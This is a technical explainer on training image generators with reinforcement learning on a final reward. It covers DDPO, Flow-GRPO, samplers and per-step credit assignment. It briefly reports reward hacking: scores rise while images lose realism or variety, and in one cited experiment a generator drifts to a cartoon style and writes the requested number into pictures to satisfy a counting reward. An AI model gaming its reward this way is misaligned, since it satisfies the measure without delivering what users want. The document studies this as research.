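# Credit assignment and reward hacking when image generators are trained on a final reward

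## How image generators are trained on a single final score

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX are neural networks that turn random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. They are first pretrained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, from which they learn to produce similar images. Pretraining does not directly target qualities users tend to care about, such as the right number of objects, legible lettering or a picture that people like. Developers therefore often add a second stage, in which the generator makes images, an automatic scorer rates them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to make highly rated images more likely.

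Training an image generator on a final score creates two problems. The first is *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each step contributed to the score. This is hard because a generator makes an image in dozens of small steps, but the scorer usually rates only the finished image. The second is *reward hacking*. Because the scorer is an imperfect measure of what people want, the score can rise while the images get worse, for example by becoming less realistic or nearly identical to one another. Both problems depend on how the generator samples an image and how the training update uses the score.

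### From noise to image

Many current image generators are flow-matching models, close relatives of the older diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes a clean image $x_0$, draws an array of Gaussian noise $x_1$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=1$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=0$ it is the clean image. The network receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) gives the training loss as the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities, averaged over images, noise draws and times. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is an average of their velocities. Near $t=1$, where the mixture is mostly noise, that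 average is vague, and a single large step would produce a blurry image.

Generation therefore runs the mixing backwards in short moves. The sampler starts from fresh noise at $t=1$, obtains a velocity $v_\theta$ from the network (the $\theta$ stands for its weights), and moves a little way against it:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,\Delta t$$

If a pixel has a clean value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0, then at $t=0.5$ the mixture is 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8. A step of $\Delta t = 0.1$ changes the pixel to 0.52, which is exactly the mixture at $t=0.4$. Each such update is a *denoising step*, and the sequence of images from the initial noise to the finished picture is a *trajectory*. (In most large systems $x_t$ is a compressed code of the image, and a separate decoder turns the final code into pixels.) The update rule numerically solves an ordinary differential equation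 (ODE) and adds no randomness, so the initial noise and the prompt determine the finished image.

Older diffusion models usually predict the noise instead of the velocity and mix image and noise in different proportions. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *DanceGRPO* that, after a rescaling, both kinds of model follow the same rule, in which the image changes by the network's output times the change in noise level. A training method for one can therefore be adapted fairly easily to the other. Notation varies between papers. Some count whole steps down from about 50, and others reverse the time scale, with noise at 0. Here $t=1$ always means noise and $t=0$ the finished image.

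### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning makes good actions more probable and bad ones less probable, which requires calculating how probable each action was. If the action is the finished image, that probability can't be calculated, because countless denoising trajectories can end in the same image and there is no way to sum over them all. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by treating every denoising step as a separate action, a method they call denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

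DDPO describes sampling as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a sequence of choices. The state consists of the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image. The policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, is a Gaussian with a known variance and a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ determined by the network's output. The sampler draws the next image from this Gaussian. The reward is a *terminal reward*, which is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score $r(x_0,c)$ of the finished image.

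Because all the earlier rewards are zero, the sum of rewards along a trajectory is just the final score, and maximising the expected sum is the same task as maximising the average score of finished images. The gain is that every piece of the probability now has an exact formula. The probability of a trajectory is a product of Gaussians:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_0 \mid c) = p(x_1)\prod_t p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)$$

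A small change in the weights alters how probable each trajectory is, but it does not alter the score of any particular finished image. So the derivative of the average score falls entirely on the probabilities. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then turns that derivative into an average that one can estimate from samples, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The initial noise drops out, since its distribution does not depend on the weights:

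$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big( r(x_0,c)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)\Big)$$

For a Gaussian with fixed variance, each term in the sum pushes the predicted mean towards the image the sampler drew. A high score strengthens the push, and a negative score reverses it.

The policy gradient formula does not differentiate $r$. It uses the score only as a number, so the scorer can be a black box. The score could be the size of a JPEG file, a count from an object detector or a judgement from a language model. ReFL, an alternative method, needs a differentiable reward model, and Xue and colleagues list its memory use in video training among its drawbacks. The weakness of the policy gradient is that it multiplies the gradient of every step by the same score.

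DDPO normalises each image's score using a running mean and standard deviation of past scores for the same prompt. The result is an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse an outcome was than a baseline, which here is the prompt's average score. Some prompts are easier than others, so without per-prompt normalisation the update would mostly reflect which prompts happened to be in the batch.

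DDPO also has a version that makes several updates from one batch of images. After the first update, the network differs slightly from the one that made the images, so the method corrects for this by weighting each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This correction becomes unreliable when the two networks differ too much, so Black and colleagues clip the ratio, and they needed to keep it within 0.0001 of 1. Each training round used 256 images of 50 steps each and made four updates.

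To test whether treating the steps separately helps, Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as one action and repeats ordinary diffusion training with more weight on high-scoring samples. On three rewards (small file size, large file size and predicted aesthetic quality), DDPO reached higher scores for the same number of calls to the scorer. DDPO also collected fresh images far more often, which alone could have explained the gap. When the experimenters let reward-weighted regression refresh its images more often, it improved up to a point but still scored lower than DDPO.

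### One round of Flow-GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought policy gradients of this kind to flow-matching models, and many papers have built on its method. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) puts the number at more than 200 since the middle of 2025. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, came from the training of language models. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, called a critic or value function, to estimate the expected score. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

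A round begins with one prompt, for which the generator produces a group of images along separate trajectories. The group size in Flow-GRPO is 24. A reward model scores each finished image, and the algorithm then normalises the scores within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has four images, with rewards 0.80, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92. The mean is 0.86, so the deviations are −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The standard deviation is about 0.0447, which gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (This divides the summed squares by four. Software that divides by three gives about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.) The second image has a negative advantage, although 0.84 may be a good score, because the advantage depends only on how a reward compares with the others in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also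 removes the size of the gaps. Rewards of 0.800, 0.804, 0.808 and 0.812 would yield the same four advantages, even if differences that small mean nothing to a human viewer.

Next, every denoising step of an image receives that image's advantage. If each trajectory has ten steps, all ten steps of the best image get 1.34 and all ten steps of the worst get −1.34, regardless of what happened at each step. A full group of 24 images then has 240 steps but at most 24 different advantages. *AdaGRPO* (June 2026) still starts from one group-normalised advantage for all the steps of a trajectory.

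The update itself compares the network being trained with the one that made the images. For each step, let $\rho$ be the new probability of the drawn image divided by the old. Training maximises the average over all images and steps of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. With a positive advantage, the expression grows as the step becomes more probable, but only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\delta$. Beyond that there is nothing to gain. With a negative advantage, the expression grows as the step becomes less probable, and the gain stops at $1-\delta$. Clipping in this way keeps a single batch from dragging the network far from where it was. Flow-GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's distribution away from that of the original model. Then the generator makes a new group, and the round repeats.

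Xue and colleagues developed a very similar algorithm at about the same time and applied it to diffusion and flow models, for video as well as images.

### Why the sampler needs added noise

The ratio $\rho$ is undefined for an ordinary flow-matching sampler. The sampler follows an ODE, so the current image fully determines the next one. The Gaussian around the mean shrinks to a single point, so there are no densities to divide. The lack of randomness at each step also limits exploration, because images in a group can differ only through their initial noise.

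*Flow-GRPO* solves both problems by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation, or SDE, which adds fresh noise at each step. With a positive $\Delta t$, as *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) arranges it, the update is

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta\,\Delta t - \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

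The first two terms are the old ODE step. The third term removes a little of the noise already in the image, which the network estimates as $\hat{x}_1$. The last term adds new noise, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and $\sigma_t$ controlling its strength. (The Flow-GRPO paper uses a time step that is negative during denoising, so its signs look different.) The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution evolves, can be used to show that with exact predictions and infinitely small steps, the noisy images at every time $t$ have the same distribution under the SDE as under the ODE.

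The first three terms together give the mean $\mu_\theta$ of the policy, and its variance is $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$. The logarithm of the ratio is then a difference of squared distances:

$$\log\rho = \frac{\lVert x_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

So a positive advantage pulls the network's mean towards the image the sampler drew, and a negative one pushes it away. The noise schedule is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which puts most of the randomness early, when $t$ is close to 1. In *Flow-GRPO*'s text-rendering experiments, $a = 0.1$ gave too little exploration and slow progress, while $a = 0.7$ worked well. Values up to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and with still more noise the images degraded so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

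*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion and trains with an ODE sampler, so adding noise at each step isn't required. Most methods that build on Flow-GRPO still keep the conversion.

### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Generating images is the slow part of each training round. Flow-GRPO saves time by using 10 denoising steps to generate training images and 40 to evaluate the model. Going from 40 to 10 steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Going down to 5 did not reliably speed up training further and sometimes slowed it.

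Using fewer steps makes the training images noticeably worse. With 40 steps, images from the SDE and the ODE are visually indistinguishable, but with 10 steps the SDE images show drifting colours and blurred detail. *Flow-GRPO* explains that training still works because the algorithm only compares images within a group, and all of them have the same disadvantage.

Part of the damage comes from the arithmetic of the sampler. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, isolate it with an artificial case in which every training image is the same picture, so that a perfect network always knows the answer. Moving from time $t$ to time $t'$ should leave noise of strength $t'$ in the image. The Flow-GRPO update leaves

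$$\sqrt{\Big(t'-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2+\sigma_t^2\Delta t}$$

which is always more. Put in $a=0.7$, start at $t=0.5$ and take one of ten equal steps, and the noise comes to 0.415 where it should be 0.400. One of forty equal steps from the same point gives 0.4758 against 0.4750. The excess per step is about 4% in the first case and under 0.2% in the second, so the error that hardly matters at 40 steps is real at 10. The network then receives images noisier than the stated time implies, and its predictions suffer.

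Zou and colleagues have the more direct evidence of how much this matters for training. Their sampler, which changes the noise schedule and removes the excess, matched the best scores of earlier samplers on the trained rewards in 13.1% to 53.2% less time. So comparing samples within a group does make a crude sampler workable, as Flow-GRPO's results show, but training still takes longer than it would with a better sampler.

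### Where the scores come from

The algorithm accepts any number as a reward, and the choice of reward determines what the generator learns. Human-preference models are the most common choice for general quality. Their developers collect people's ratings of images, or choices between them, and train a network to predict those judgments. HPS (Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward recur in this literature. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of user preferences. *Flow-GRPO* describes ImageReward as covering agreement with the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness. The older LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and it scores the image without using the prompt.

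Detectors and text readers check more definite properties. GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, such as "a photo of four giraffes", tests whether the picture contains the right things in the right number, colour and position. For lettering, a text-recognition program reads the image, and the reward depends on how well the text it finds matches the words in the prompt. These scores are easy to interpret but narrow, since a picture with the right number of giraffes can still be ugly.

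Vision-language models, which produce text about an image, are more flexible. Black and colleagues had one of them, LLaVA, describe each generated picture and rewarded the generator when the description was close in meaning to the prompt. The prompts put animals into unlikely activities. The original generator never succeeded on some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on one of those prompts alone would have had nothing to reinforce. The generator improved on them only because progress on other prompts carried over. Nearly all the pictures also drifted towards a cartoon style that the prompts hadn't requested, and in a separate counting task the generator learned to write the number into the picture.

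### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The headline experiments start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and train it separately on different rewards. With GenEval as the reward, accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%. With the text reader, accuracy in rendering words rose from 59% to 92%. A third run used PickScore and raised it from 21.72 to 23.31. (The survey by Liu, He and Li attaches the 63-to-95 figure to text rendering, which is a slip.) The breakdown of the GenEval result in *Flow-GRPO* shows where the improvement came from:

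| GenEval category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The base model could already draw single objects and mostly got colours right, but it lacked control over the number and arrangement of objects. A single score on the finished image was enough to teach it that control. The paper lists GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger general model, at 0.84 overall for comparison. These runs included the KL penalty; runs without it reached about the same task scores but lost image quality or variety.

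The 95% result warrants some caution because the test used the same scorer as the training, though with different prompts. Tests on other material are more informative. A model trained on 60 object classes improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 classes absent from its training. Training on prompts for two, three or four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48, though more than half of the pictures were still wrong. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional spatial arrangement rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

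## Why one final score says little about each denoising step

Giving every denoising step the same final score still produces an unbiased policy gradient, as long as the network being updated made the images (the on-policy case). The update therefore points in the right direction on average, and with enough images, the estimate for each step converges on the true effect of changing the network's behaviour at that step. Papers on credit assignment often call the shared score inaccurate, which suggests a biased update, but the problem is variance, because the estimate from any one batch can be far from the average.

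*ReDiF* (2025), a method for training generators that need fewer steps, states that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the actions in the trajectory leaves the gradient unbiased. Normalising by batch statistics breaks this condition slightly, because the mean includes the image's own score, the standard deviation varies from round to round, and clipping cuts off extreme advantages. *ReDiF* accepts the small bias because normalising lowers the variance. In GRPO with a group of 24, including an image's own score in the mean shortens the expected gradient by 1/24 and leaves its direction unchanged.

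### Splitting the score into steps

Let $V(x_t)$ be the final score to expect, on average, if the generator continues from the noisy image $x_t$. This is the value function, and it also depends on the prompt. At $t=0$ nothing remains to happen, so $V(x_0)=r(x_0)$. With $\bar r$ for the prompt's average score, the following identity holds for every trajectory, because the intermediate values cancel in pairs:

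$$r(x_0)-\bar r = \big(V(x_1)-\bar r\big) + \sum_t \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = V(x_{t-\Delta t})-V(x_t)$$

The first bracket is the change in the expected final score due to the initial noise. Each $\delta_t$ is the change due to the random draw at one step. Its average before the draw is zero, since $V(x_t)$ already averages over everything that could happen next. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the final score.

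Now take the update at a single step. It multiplies the final score by $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)$, which also averages to zero over the possible draws. Earlier changes in $V$ are already settled when the draw happens, so their products with $g_t$ average to zero. Later changes average to zero whatever the draw turned out to be, so their products vanish too. What survives is

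$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,(r-\bar r)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,\delta_t\big]$$

The other steps' changes contribute nothing to the average update, but they do add scatter to each estimate of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that all images in a group start from the same initial noise, so the first bracket drops out of the comparison, and that every step contributes equally to the variance. With 10 steps, one step explains 1/10 of the variance in the final scores. The other nine steps supply the remaining 9/10, which acts as noise with a standard deviation three times that of the signal. With 40 steps, one step explains 1/40, and the ratio rises to about 6.2. Matching the precision we would get from knowing $\delta_t$ takes roughly 10 times as many images with 10 steps and 40 times as many with 40 steps. If the images start from different initial noise, and that noise accounts for half of the variance,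 one step's share falls to 1/20 with 10 steps and 1/80 with 40 steps.

Other applications of reinforcement learning can reduce this scatter by crediting an action only with the rewards that follow it. That changes nothing here because, as *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) notes, the reward still to come at every step is the whole final score. A theorem in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) rewrites the policy gradient with a value function of this kind, defined on the advantage instead of the raw score. The slope of $V$ replaces the sampled noise in the formula and gives the direction in which changing the noisy image would improve the expected result. The theorem guarantees lower variance only while the trained network stays close to the one that made the samples, and using it requires an estimate of that slope.

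In practice, however, $V$ is unknown. Running the reward model on each $x_t$ is a poor substitute, because a noisy intermediate image generally contains too little clean visual information for the model to judge. *Know Your Step* (Yue, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason standard methods score only the finished image and share the result among all steps.

### Early steps set the layout and late steps the texture

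For simplicity, the arithmetic above assumed that every step contributes equally. In practice, steps differ in how much they contribute and in what they can change. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* derives this difference from the statistics of natural images.

A picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The spatial frequency $k$ measures how quickly a pattern alternates. In natural images, power falls with frequency roughly as $1/|k|^{\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, whereas Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. The mixing formula gives the image a weight of $1-t$ and the noise a weight of $t$, and power grows with the square of the weight. The signal-to-noise ratio at frequency $k$ is therefore

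$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k)=\Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

At any time $t$, broad patterns stand out more clearly than fine ones. As $t$ falls, the first factor grows and finer and finer patterns rise above the noise. A pattern with frequency $k$ emerges when the ratio passes 1, at $t=1/(1+|k|^{\alpha/2})$. For example, if $\alpha=2$ and we measure frequency so that a pattern with $k=1$ has the same power as the noise, that pattern emerges at $t=0.5$. A pattern four times broader emerges at $t=0.8$, and one four times finer only at $t=0.2$.

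For a prompt such as "a photo of four giraffes", the early steps largely decide how many animals there are and where they stand, and the late steps work out the pattern of the hide. A step near the end can hardly add a missing giraffe. If the picture has only three, every step still receives the same negative advantage, including late steps that rendered the hide perfectly well. (The derivation concerns pixels, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 denoises a compressed code. The code keeps the spatial arrangement of the picture, so the order from coarse to fine probably carries over, but the exact times need not.)

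How much early and late steps each contribute must also depend on the reward. Texture barely affects a counting reward, so the variance in that reward should come mostly from early steps. *Stepwise Credit Assignment* tracked the PickScore of the predicted clean image during denoising for 256 GenEval prompts, and found the largest changes in the early steps. The variance problem is worse for steps that contribute less. If a late step explains only 1% of the variance in the final score, the noise in its update is about ten times the signal.

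### Bad steps in good images

A shared score can also reward a mistake. Suppose an early step gives an object the wrong colour, later steps correct it, and the finished image scores well. Every step then receives a positive advantage, so the update makes the early step more likely to produce the wrong colour from the same noisy image.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* illustrates this with two trajectories for one prompt. At each step, the researchers predicted a clean image from the noisy one and scored it with PickScore. One trajectory's score dipped at $t=0.86$ and then recovered, while the other's dropped sharply at $t=0.71$. Both finished at about 0.90, so Flow-GRPO would treat them almost identically even though their scores changed differently along the way.

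Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, found the same irregularity in ten-step trajectories. They stopped the noisy sampler after each step, completed the image with the deterministic ODE, and scored the result. The scores often went up and down from step to step. Two of the plotted trajectories lost reward at the fifth step, but that step still received a larger advantage than the fifth step of other trajectories because the final images of those two scored higher.

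These curves are suggestive, but they do not measure $V$. The ODE completion is one particular image, though Tong and colleagues interpret it as an average over the images that the SDE could have produced from the same point. Its score can differ from the average score of those images, so some of the dips may be errors in the estimate rather than errors by the generator.

The unbiasedness result also limits the harm that rewarded mistakes can do. For example, a wrong colour might lower the expected final score by 0.02, while everything else in the trajectory shifts the score randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the random part is Gaussian and such mistakes are too rare to move the group average, about 34% of the trajectories with the mistake will still beat the average and reinforce it, but the other 66% will discourage it, and the average effect is negative. If later steps always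 repaired the error without lowering the score in some other way, the expected score would not fall, and a reward on the finished image would not discourage the error. Rewarded mistakes are an effect of variance on individual trajectories, and they mainly slow learning.

### Leftover noise in the scored images

Averaging over more images reduces the variance of the policy gradient estimate, but it does not correct for differences between the images scored in training and the images users receive. The estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the average score under the noisy training sampler. The deployed generator usually follows the ODE instead, and its images may have a different average score.

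Part of the difference is visible grain, which comes from the excess noise in Flow-GRPO's update. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* explains that the sampler keeps to the original noise schedule without allowing for the excess, so the finished image still contains noise. Preference models then judge grainy images. Comparing images within a group cancels any drop in score that they all share, so grain does harm when it changes the ranking, for instance by hiding more fine detail in one image than in another.

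The paper's remedy, Flow-CPS, fixes the total amount of noise in advance. Let $t'=t-\Delta t$ be the time after the step, $\hat x_0$ the predicted clean image and $\hat x_1$ the predicted noise. The update is

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\cos\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\hat x_1+t'\sin\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\epsilon$$

The setting $\eta$, between 0 and 1, splits the noise between the old part the network has identified and a fresh draw $\epsilon$. The squares of sine and cosine add to 1, so the total strength is always $t'$. At $t'=0.4$ and $\eta=0.7$, the old noise has strength 0.182 and the new noise 0.356, which combine to 0.400. Flow-GRPO's update gave 0.415 in the corresponding example.

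With PickScore as the reward, training FLUX.1-dev raised the score from 22.06 to 24.25 with Flow-CPS and to 23.90 with the original sampler. For FLUX.1-schnell, which makes an image in four steps, the score rose from 21.86 to 23.78 with Flow-CPS and to 23.39 with the original sampler. The evaluation images contained no added noise, so these differences reflect what the generators learned. The gap was small in text rendering (0.975 with Flow-CPS and 0.966 with the original sampler), and both samplers reached 0.97 on GenEval with a KL penalty. This pattern makes sense if grain interferes more with judging beauty than with counting objects.

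The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the grain, because Flow-CPS also does not divide by the variance $2\sigma_t^2$ in the log-probability. This gives relatively more weight to steps with more fresh noise. Making the same change to Flow-GRPO sped up early training but made little difference to the final result, so some of Flow-CPS's faster start may come from the altered weighting.

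A sampler can add the right amount of noise and still produce the wrong distribution of images. Zou and colleagues prove that Flow-CPS makes the samples less spread out than they should be. When a noisy image could still become a cat or a dog, the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ is an average of the two. Flow-CPS builds the next state around that average, whereas a correct sampler would preserve the difference between the possibilities. Zou and colleagues' own sampler, PRECISE, also uses the predicted clean image but takes the amount of fresh noise from the SDE. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten steps, against a reference that divided each step into 400. At about twice Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, a single step of the Flow-GRPO type had an average error of 0.485, and a PRECISE step had an average error of 0.048.

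They also trained the same model with each sampler on a combination of PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS. ImageReward took no part in the training:

| Sampler | PickScore, 10 steps | ImageReward, 10 steps | PickScore, 30 steps | ImageReward, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 23.242 | 1.627 | 23.227 | 1.528 |
| Flow-CPS | 23.670 | 1.607 | 23.288 | 1.542 |
| PRECISE | 23.745 | 1.615 | 23.421 | 1.548 |

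Flow-CPS beats the original sampler on PickScore by 0.43 with 10 steps and by 0.06 with 30, as one would expect if the excess noise matters most when steps are large, but the 10-step runs also had three times as many training iterations. On ImageReward, the cleaner samplers show no consistent advantage, and the original is slightly ahead with 10 steps. Each setting had only one training run, and no people judged the images. The evidence that cleaner sampling speeds up optimisation of the trained reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better pictures.

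### When the noisy and deterministic samplers drift apart

The SDE and the ODE can give different results even when both are solved without numerical error. They match only if the noise the SDE adds cancels the noise it removes, which requires the network's predictions to match the actual distribution of noisy images. Training on a final reward changes the predictions but constrains only the finished images, so the predictions can stop matching that distribution at intermediate times.

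Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, compared average scores for noisy and deterministic sampling. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, using ImageReward as the reward and 1.2 times the standard noise. After 200 training steps, the deterministic sampler's ImageReward score had risen from 0.32 to 0.92, while the noisy sampler scored 1.03. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to deterministic sampling. The noisy images scored higher, whereas leftover grain would have lowered their scores.

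In a longer run with PickScore as the reward, the gap in ImageReward shrank from 0.160 before training to 0.020 after 1,400 steps. Sheng and colleagues conclude that such gaps consistently narrow, but the gap in PickScore itself rose from 0.115 to 0.178 at step 800, then fell to 0.090 at step 1,400. It jumped to 0.907 when training collapsed shortly afterwards. In another experiment, on FLUX.1 with a method that mixes ODE and SDE steps, the gap approached zero, and the deterministic images scored higher on ImageReward.

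The paper also proves an upper bound on the gap. At high noise levels, this bound grows with the square of the noise level. These results make a large loss at deployment unlikely while training is stable. They do not settle the dispute over grain, because the experiments used a sampler designed to preserve the image distribution at high noise levels. An average gap also does not show whether noise changes the ranking within a group.

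### What the shared score can still teach

The variance derivation explains how one score per image could produce Flow-GRPO's large gains on GenEval. Over many images, the contributions of other steps average out, leaving each step's own effect. The final score also includes delayed effects, which a step-by-step score can easily miss. If an early change looks harmless at first but ruins the composition ten steps later, the damage is visible in the finished image.

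The improvement can extend beyond the trained reward. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* reports a comparison in which Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, with GenEval as a separate test. Without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, training raised the model's GenEval score from 0.28 to 0.60 and its counting score from 0.15 to 0.67. The paper's own method, which gives each step a separate signal, also reached 0.60 on GenEval. With guidance, it scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68.

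Slower training is the clearer drawback of giving every denoising step the same score. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that TreeGRPO, which compares several continuations of the same intermediate image, trained 2.4 times faster at similar quality, and they attribute the gain to lower gradient variance.

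## Scoring the predicted image at every step

Without the value function $V$, a training method has to estimate how much each denoising step changes the expected final score. Ordinary reward models are designed for clean images, so *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) gives two ways to score a noisy one: train a new scorer that accepts noisy images, or predict the clean image and score that with an existing model. The 2026 methods Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, DenseGRPO and TP-GRPO all score the predicted clean image. They differ mainly in how they turn those scores into advantages.

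### From a noisy image to a gain

The cheapest prediction uses the velocity that the sampler has already computed. Following that velocity in a straight line to $t=0$ gives

$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

This requires no extra call to the generator. With a perfect network, $\hat x_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, a result known as Tweedie's formula. A more compute-intensive method solves the ODE from $t$ to 0 in several short steps, computing a new velocity at each one. It produces one particular image, which is usually much sharper than the average.

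The reward model then scores the prediction, which gives $\hat r_t = r(\hat x_0, c)$. A denoising step from $t$ to $t'=t-\Delta t$ receives the change in this score, its *gain*:

$$\hat\delta_t = \hat r_{t'} - \hat r_t$$

The gain is an estimate of $\delta_t$, the change in $V$, with the score of the predicted image in place of the expected final score. When we add up the gains along a trajectory, each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

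$$\sum_t \hat\delta_t = r(x_0,c) - \hat r_1$$

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, starts every trajectory in a group from the same initial noise. The starting score $\hat r_1$ is then the same for all of them, so their total gains rank them exactly as their final scores do. This would hold even if the intermediate scores were random numbers, because those scores cancel when the gains are summed. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the gains divide it well among the steps.

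### Two trajectories with the same total

Suppose a generator makes two images from the same initial noise in three steps. The predicted-image scores are 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90 for trajectory A, and 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 for trajectory B. Flow-GRPO looks only at the final scores. Both are 0.90, so neither image beats the group average and no step gets any credit. The gains do differ, and there are two common ways to normalise them:

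| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of A | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gains of B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A, joint normalisation | 0.53 | −1.87 | 1.34 | 0 |
| B, joint normalisation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0 |
| A, per-step normalisation | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, per-step normalisation | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Joint normalisation pools all six gains, subtracts their mean (0.133) and divides by their standard deviation (0.125). A's second step, the only one that lowered the score, gets a negative advantage that is by far the largest in magnitude. Per-step normalisation compares A and B separately at each step. With two trajectories, the one with the larger gain gets 1 and the other gets −1, whether the gains differ by 0.10, as at step 1, or by 0.30, as at step 2.

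Per-step normalisation also means that a trajectory's summed advantages no longer reflect its total improvement. Trajectories A and B both improved by 0.40, but A's advantages add up to 1 and B's to −1. Joint normalisation divides every gain by the same number, so it preserves the steps' relative weights.

Joint normalisation also has a weakness, because it subtracts the same mean from every step even though typical gains differ between steps. If late gains are always close to zero and the overall mean is positive, late steps get negative advantages in every trajectory. This constant shift doesn't change the average update when training is on-policy, but it adds variance.

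### Three ways of using the gains

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* completes each noisy image with five ODE steps and normalises reward gains jointly across steps. Early gains tend to be larger, and the paper argues that normalising each step separately would amplify the noise in late steps, where little changes. In its test with PickScore, the model learned faster with joint normalisation, although both versions ended at similar scores.

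*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) normalises the gains separately at each step and changes how much noise the sampler adds. With Flow-GRPO's usual setting of $a=0.7$, every plotted trajectory lost score at one of the last steps. Lowering $a$ to 0.5 gave a better balance of positive and negative gains there, while raising it to 0.8 produced more variety at the start and a worse imbalance near the end. *DenseGRPO* therefore tunes the noise for each step before training begins. It samples many trajectories, counts the positive and negative gains at each step, and raises that step's noise a little if the counts are nearly equal or lowers it if they are not.

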